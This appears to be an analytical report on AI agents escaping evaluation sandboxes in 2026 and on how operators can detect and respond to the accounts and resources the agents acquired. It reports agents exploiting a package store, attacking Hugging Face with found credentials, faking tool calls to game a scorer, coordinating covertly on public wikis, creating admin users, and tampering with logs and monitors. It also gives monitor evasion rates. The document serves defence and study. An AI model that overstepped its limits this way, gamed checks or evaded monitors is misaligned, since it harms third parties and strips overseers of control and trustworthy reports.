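In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. On 8 July, they exploited a flaw in the store to reach the public internet.

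METR and the non-profit Redwood Research later examined the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two and did not use them in the attack.

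OpenAI did not name the services. Quartz (2026) reports that a Reuters source identified one as Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal probably hosted the relay, because OpenAI's later technical report describes agents sending traffic through an application that a Modal customer had put online. The storage account was probably the one at a company the report calls only "Organization 1". The table combines OpenAI's two descriptions and adds the Hugging Face users' credentials, which were not among the four.

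| Access | How the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's account at Organization 1 | Login details in a public archive of pasted text | Stored credentials, data and attack files, 9–13 July |
| A Modal customer's application | Open to anyone on the internet | Ran code and relayed traffic to Hugging Face |
| Two other accounts | Publicly exposed credentials | Read from them |
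| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | A public dataset | Uploaded files and, with the help of software flaws, got further into Hugging Face |

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did try to register Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, the day the agents found the users' credentials. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen the agents successfully create any accounts, and its technical report describes no new account on an outside service. An alert on these attempts could have come most of a day before the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. But the agents reached the internet through relays, so OpenAI's network logs might have shown only traffic to its own package store.

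Agents can also get a server this way. On 26 May, in unrelated research, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens. They first wrote to a user's repository at 20:04. By 20:54, they were sending a Google search through a small relay program they had installed on Hugging Face's hosting service. They got a working machine in 50 minutes without a mailbox, a bot check or a payment, though a host like this is probably far too small to run a copy of the model.

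### What a found credential leaves behind

When an agent uses somebody else's credentials, the first sign may be a login without a prior registration. An operator with a decrypting proxy can look for authenticated requests to services for which it hasn't given the agent an account. It can also search transcripts for access keys, since many services start theirs with a recognisable prefix. Neither search would have detected use of the Modal application, which needed no login. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, Modal's chief technology officer said anyone on the internet could use it to run code. The evidence in that case was the traffic and the unfamiliar programs running in the customer's environment.

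The account's owner may notice files they did not upload, and the service may detect an old token being used from a new network. The Organization 1 storage account helped connect two separate investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored in it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering the break-in, and had come across the same account in its own investigation.

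Agents may use found credentials even where registering would be easy. *OpenAI’s rogue agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that collected exposed keys and used them to query a public FBI database of crime statistics. The researchers noted that almost anyone could get such a key. The agents' activity appeared on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. The requests included the crime-data queries and one person's key.

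Breaking into machines leaves different traces. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Every five seconds, a script on the compromised servers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. Requests at such regular intervals can stand out in a connection log, although ordinary monitoring software also makes them.

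### Tokens that pass from one agent to another

An agent can also use access that another agent obtained. In UK AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI says Sol used it while checking whether a machine in the test network was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service. Sol also tried to recover an account, which normally makes the service email the account's registered address.

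The token probably came from an account that Claude Mythos 5 had opened, since Mythos 5 took all the other unsanctioned actions in that test. If so, the only registration was in Mythos 5's run. An operator who checked each run separately could have found the registration and ended the investigation without noticing that a second agent was using the account.

Sharing happened on a much larger scale in the Hugging Face incident. The agent that found the 14 users' credentials posted them on a message board that agents had built inside Artifactory, where others could pick them up. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

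When there is no new registration to find, an operator can look for the same credential in several transcripts, searching all runs, including those that started after the first agent finished. Wijk and colleagues had to do something similar to match messages to the agents that wrote them. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant ones.

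Agents can tamper with transcripts, though. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had faked at least one tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small tests aimed at fooling the benchmark's scorer. An agent could hide a login the same way, but setting up the fakes left visible evidence earlier in the transcript. The operator's network logs provide an independent check if the agent cannot alter them too.

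### A German wiki and other open sites

Some websites let anyone write on them without an account. On older wikis in particular, a visitor can often edit a page and sign it with any name. Agents can use such a page to store notes for later runs or pass messages to each other.

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found agents using a German programmers' wiki in this way. Reuters reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents, who shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the number at nearly 17,000, on a site that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox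 on public wiki*. Counting each name as a registered account would badly misrepresent what happened.

The researchers had gone looking for agents after the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the programs it named included one that many of them ran on.

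According to the wiki's edit history, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or more than one a minute. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". The agents stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

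Several clues connected the agents to OpenAI, though not equally well:

- About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have typed those names.
- About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. So do a great many other companies.
- OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the activity. This is harder to explain by coincidence, and two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's.

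OpenAI has since acknowledged the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but the evidence about other sites is weaker. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) cites six sets of investigators who found more than ten. A volunteer group told Axios in September that it had traced likely activity to at least 14. One volunteer had given the German wiki's data to an AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and phrases.

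Most of those finds consisted of a few posts, and the volunteers could not say who was running the agents. Nolan describes close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

A wiki page only partly fits the definition of an independent resource. It remains available after a run ends, and any agent with web access can read it, but the moderator controls it. An agent also cannot use it to pay for anything or run a program. The page is mainly useful to an agent for storing instructions and credentials for other agents.

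The operator might see agents on unrelated tasks repeatedly visiting the same obscure site. The sign-up rule above would not raise an alert, because no agent opened a registration page. Willison thinks some of the edits reached the wiki as ordinary page requests. If so, a rule that looked for submitted forms would also have missed them. A decrypting proxy could still have recorded the unusually long web addresses that carried the messages.

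### Expanding a delegated account

An agent may be able to get more resources without leaving its operator's systems. Suppose a company gives an agent a cloud key so that it can run one server at $0.50 an hour. If the agent starts seven more, the daily cost rises from $12 to $96, and somebody will probably notice. One extra server at a cent an hour adds only about $7 a month, which is easy to overlook on a company's bill. In both cases, the cloud account's activity log should record when the agent started the servers and which key it used.

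The company can shut these servers down, so they remain delegated resources. But if the agent has created a second key or user inside the account, cancelling the original key may not end its access.

OpenAI's agents did this with the package store. The company had given many of them the same Artifactory credential for installing software. According to its technical report, agents exploited a flaw on 26 June to gain administrator rights with that credential, and within 25 minutes had created two users with those rights. OpenAI discovered unauthorised access on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the store offline, and rebuilt it. When it cleaned up after the later break-ins on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. All these accounts were on a service OpenAI hosted, so a search for external registrations would have missed them.

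The message board also grew out of delegated access. Agents given access only to install packages found that they could also create folders in the store's cache, and they wrote messages in the folder names. In place of an account registration, this left a stream of new folders where agents were only supposed to download software.

Some access also outlasted the agents that first obtained it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to create new administrator credentials for themselves, then took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud. They also created load balancers there, which pass internet traffic to the machines behind them. These agents could open a public route through their operator's own cloud account, whereas Sol, in UK AISI's test, had registered with outside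 companies to make its server public.

Three alerts reached OpenAI's staff during this period. The first, on 27 June, concerned a machine scanning the internal network, the second followed the outage, and the third, on 19 July, concerned unusual requests about identities and permissions. Activity inside the company's systems triggered all three. The first could have exposed the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

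### Payment without an account

Some newer payment systems remove the registration step altogether. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay for each request without opening an account:

1. The agent requests a page, some data or the use of an AI model.
2. The seller's server replies with status code 402 ("payment required"), a price and the address of a cryptocurrency wallet.
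3. The agent's wallet software signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and sends the payment to the public ledger. The server then returns what the agent asked for.

The seller does not need a name, an email address or a password. It can recognise a returning customer by the wallet's address, but that address does not identify the person or agent behind it. Customers usually pay in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the same value as an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

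A decrypting proxy would show a 402 reply followed by a second, successful request to the same address, but a connection log might show only an ordinary exchange with the seller. The public ledger records the transfer, so an operator that knows the wallet's address can list every payment from it, including any that the agent makes after leaving the operator's systems. The seller's records should show what the agent bought.

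The agent still has to get money into the wallet, and that transfer is often easier to trace. If the operator funded it, the transfer is in the operator's records. If somebody bought the cryptocurrency with a card, the exchange usually knows who they are. Money that the agent earned from strangers or found in a wallet with an exposed key is harder to connect to anyone.

None of the summer's incidents is known to have involved a successful payment of this kind. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money and found none, and OpenAI's technical report describes its agents gaining access through credentials and software flaws. Stripe's figures for agent spending have grown rapidly, but this growth is weak evidence about accountless payment because Stripe's wallet belongs to a registered user. For now, accountless payment matters mostly because it could let an agent with money buy data or computing power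 without creating the sign-up record an operator expects to find.

### What a clean registration log can establish

A log with no registrations is most useful for answering a narrow question, such as whether an agent has opened a mailbox or bought a domain. If the operator can see all the agent's traffic and its complete transcript, finding no attempt to register is good evidence that the agent has no new account of its own, but weak evidence that it has acquired no resources. If only 2 of the 10 runs that acquired resources in the earlier example had registered an account, finding no registration would cut the odds of acquisition by less than a fifth.

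It is somewhat reassuring that the owner of a found account can change its password at any time. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials and blocked the attackers on 13 July, the remaining agents noticed that their keys had stopped working. An agent that wanted to keep running for months would have good reason to get an account in its own name, or a wallet that only it controlled. A log with no new registrations is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting, independent presence than against short-term misuse of other people's resources.

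But a large group of agents may not need any one credential to last. OpenAI's agents shared new keys as they found them, and on the company's own systems, later agents regained access with material that earlier agents had left behind. An operator that found no new account registrations would still need to check for unfamiliar logins, new users inside its own services, and machines nobody requested.

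## Monitoring for registrations and responding to them

An operator has the most control over a registration before it happens. If the network blocks the agent's connection to a registrar, nobody has to work out later what the account was for. But blocking every site where an agent might sign up would also block some of its work, so operators need ways to detect the registrations they can't prevent and a plan for closing the accounts.

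### Limits on destinations and requests

An allowlist restricts an agent to specified hosts, and an operator can enforce it by refusing DNS lookups and connections for all others. A read-only limit lets the agent fetch pages but blocks requests that submit data. Enforcing this limit requires a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic.

In the invented log, the agent's job was to submit a change to its company's documentation on code.example. The table shows how each limit would have affected that change and the agent's two attempts to open accounts.

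| Limit | Sign-up with the registrar | Sign-up with the code host | Documentation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of packages.example and code.example | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read-only on every site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allowlist, plus permission to submit only to /docs/pulls | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The last row gives the best result, but someone has to list every permitted submission, which is practical only for an agent with a narrow, routine job. A read-only limit suits research better, although it prevents the agent from logging in anywhere and blocks search tools that use POST for lookups.

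An allowlist and a read-only limit can both fail. An allowlist for UK AISI's test would probably have included GitHub, where Claude Mythos 5 opened its false accounts, and OpenAI's agents got out through a package store they had permission to use. A read-only limit would not have stopped any wiki edits that OpenAI's agents made through ordinary page requests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff, who suggested that models told only to read have to find clever ways to leave information behind.

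Since the summer, the organisations involved have mostly chosen to cut agents off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside companies that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to block internet access by default, allow an outside connection only to the model itself, and verify this before each evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) rules out live internet access during frontier training and describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break the isolation. US government agencies published voluntary guidance in October. The guidance recommends a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for any access an agent needs, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

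These measures are for training and testing, where an agent can often do without the web. Agents sold to customers usually need it, so these products tend to offer adjustable limits. When OpenAI gave the cloud version of its coding agent Codex internet access in 2025, users could restrict it to listed domains and to requests that retrieve data rather than submit it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which rules allow particular actions and a classifier reviews the rest.

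Instructions take little effort to write and can help. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since a model may explain away a false statement about its surroundings. In one experiment, Anthropic replayed the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. But OpenAI's agents posted on outside websites despite instructions not to, so an operator can't rely on instructions alone.

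An agent also needs a working way to give up. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and it tried to give up seven more times. During the same run, it got into an outside organisation's machine and collected more credentials there. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that a challenge has a solution before they start.

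### Reviewing an action before it runs

A live monitor is usually a second model that reads what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as submitting a form.
2. If an explicit rule allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the classifier compares it with a set of rules about what to block.
3. If the action matches a blocking rule, the classifier denies it and gives the agent a reason. The agent keeps running and can try something else.
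4. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action.

Anthropic built a stricter monitor after the July incidents. It checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its own incidents, including the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases. In the third, an internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, got into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it realised that its target was real. The after-the-fact monitor in the last row reads transcripts once the actions are over.

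| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor | Reliably caught, no rate given | Reliably caught, no rate given | Reliably caught, no rate given |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged, because the model wrote about the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

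Anthropic counts auto mode as a success in two of the three cases, and the rule about three denials helps to explain why the third is so different. If the classifier denied each action independently with probability p, the expected number of actions needed to reach three denials in a row would be

(1 − p³) / [p³(1 − p)].

That comes to about 7 actions for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7, but more than 3,000 for the internal model. Real denials aren't independent, since in a limited number of replays Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the classifier blocked again. Anthropic thinks the internal model's run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted.

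These results don't measure how well the monitors detect registrations. The cyber classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of the instructions, probably because they described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But they are built to detect attacks, so an agent that opens a mailbox while updating a website would give them little to detect.

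Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers or auto mode in its hacking tests because they flag too much there. It built the new live monitor with these incidents in mind, so the monitor should at least catch them. Anthropic has not published the monitor's false alarm rate. The monitor's two triggers might have missed the registrations in UK AISI's test, where agents were allowed to use the internet and did not try to break out of the test environment.

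A monitor that knows what the task allows would work better for registrations. Anthropic recommends giving the monitor the scope of the exercise and having it watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity. For the documentation agent, the scope could prohibit opening accounts. That would justify the monitor stopping the agent from completing the registrar's sign-up form, even though filling in a form is harmless in itself.

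Live monitoring is riskier during training, because a model might learn to evade the monitor instead of to behave. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion, and some high-risk environments were still on hold at the end of August.

### Reading the reasoning afterwards

The after-the-fact monitor uses a Claude Opus 4.8 model to read each transcript and a second stage to filter what that model flags. It did worst on the incident with the real registration, where Mythos 5's claims that the internet was simulated misled it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

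But always removing the reasoning would be a mistake. In the internal model's case, the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results, and it caught the incident only because the model described the harm it had done in its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have someone review any transcript that either run flags. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

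*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models on a recreation of UK AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

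Asking the agent about a registration is not a good substitute for reading the transcript. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to complete a task by unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often had not mentioned it in their reasoning either.

A monitor for registrations can avoid some of this by checking only whether the agent submitted a sign-up form. The tool calls normally show that, whether or not the agent believed the site was real. The person who reviews the alert can assess the agent's explanation.

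### Searching old transcripts

To save time, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. It included the Opus 4.6 incident, which was about seven months old by then.

The later search of 481 million transcripts also covered the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. A search for registrations should include these logs because a subagent may fill in the form. The first pass narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to read, but Claude never saw anything the first pass missed.

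Anthropic reported only whether this search found other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. That standard would leave out a mailbox an agent opened but never used, so the result does not show how many accounts Claude models have opened. An operator would need a separate search to count them. The same two stages would work, with simple text matching first and then a model reading the matches.

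| What to search for | What it may reveal | Example from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted sign-up forms, confirmation codes and welcome messages | An attempted or completed registration | Mythos 5's PyPI account |
| Names, addresses and passwords the agent made up | A false identity, and the details needed to take over the account | The second GitHub account, which posed as a reviewer |
| Disposable mail, dynamic DNS and tunnel providers | A free mailbox or public address | GPT-5.6 Sol's DNS and tunnel accounts |
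| Account-recovery requests and appeals | An effort to get or keep access | Sol's attempted account recovery |
| Keys and tokens the operator did not issue | An account from another run or another person | The GitHub token that Sol reused |
| Notes addressed to other agents | Accounts that later runs may use | The instructions Mythos 5 left on GitHub |

OpenAI reports that Sol also tried to get around limits on how many requests it could make. Software often misbehaves this way, but when it happens in the same transcript as a recovery attempt and several new accounts, it is a good reason to read the whole run.

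The operator should compare the results with its list of delegated accounts, then search every other run for the details of any unexplained account. The text matching should also cover failed attempts, because an agent that failed to register in one run may have succeeded in another.

Past runs can be searched only if somebody kept the transcripts. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that companies buying AI security tests should ask whether the tester could identify, months later, which runs used a faulty set-up. Irregular said its customers' disclosures traced back to one problem in one test scenario. A customer without its own records would have had to rely on Irregular to find out whether its runs were affected.

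### From the first alert to clean-up

An operator that finds an unexplained account should first pause every run that could use it. UK AISI's one-hour shutdown in July covered all runs of the evaluation, so it also stopped the agents that were reusing another run's GitHub accounts.

Pausing a machine is better than deleting it, because the agent may have saved a password or key on it. The operator should copy the transcript, the network logs and the machine's disk, and ask the service to keep its records. The US guidance recommends preserving the model's weights and its environment to the extent investigators need them. It also advises operators to decide beforehand when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it.

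The operator should next follow the sign-up chain in both directions. Suppose the agent in the invented log used its registrar account to buy a domain. The registrar's confirmation email leads back to a mailbox. Other messages there may lead to a cloud account, whose activity log may show a server that uses the new domain. The operator should finish listing the linked accounts before closing any of them, because each may be the only way into the next.

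| Account | Before closing it |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Change the password, read the messages for other sign-ups, and close it last because it can reset the others |
| Code host | Save the activity history, withdraw proposed changes and revoke access tokens |
| Cloud account | Copy and stop any machines, then delete extra keys and users |
| Domain | Point it away from the agent's server, and keep it registered until no account depends on it |
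| Cryptocurrency wallet | Move any money to a wallet the agent has never had access to; nobody can close a wallet |

Changing a password may not end open sessions, and access tokens often keep working afterwards, so the operator should end all sessions and revoke tokens separately. The operator should act especially quickly when the agent has used a disposable mailbox, because on some of these services anyone who knows the address can read its messages and use them to reset the passwords of accounts linked to it.

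Taking over an account without telling the provider can cause further problems, especially if the agent registered under a false name. The provider may also be able to find accounts that the operator has missed, for example by searching for the same email address or network connection. UK AISI approached GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the model had contacted. UK AISI also contacted other affected people and organisations.

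If an account harmed nobody, a short note to the provider may be enough. The US guidance uses "control incident" only for significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. One unused mailbox might not qualify, but the guidance also asks organisations to voluntarily share near-misses with the government.

Before restarting the agents, the operator should test the controls that failed. The guidance lists monitors, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms among the things to check. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By the start of October, AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designed evaluations, and it was resuming most of its work.

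### How far to trust the monitors

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

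Both parts of that judgement matter here because a lack of alarms isn't reassuring if the monitoring is weak, and limited abilities offer less protection with each new model. METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe, though, rather than whether a monitor can spot a sign-up form. The July date also makes its conclusions weaker evidence about the live monitor Anthropic announced at the end of August.

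AISI's December findings concern the more general problem of monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make AI systems monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

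According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had only managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can do more thinking without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

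In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

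OpenAI also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better base models and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can make written reasoning easier for a model to control. Unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but together the findings suggest this trend.

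AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Registering an account often meets both conditions. The agent has to contact an outside service, and Mythos 5's PyPI registration took hundreds of actions. But a service that accepts agents may open an account in response to a single command, so a monitor would have only one action to catch and hardly any reasoning to read.

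An operator should therefore give most weight to records the agent cannot change, such as a proxy log on a separate machine. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their reasoning remained transparent as they did so.
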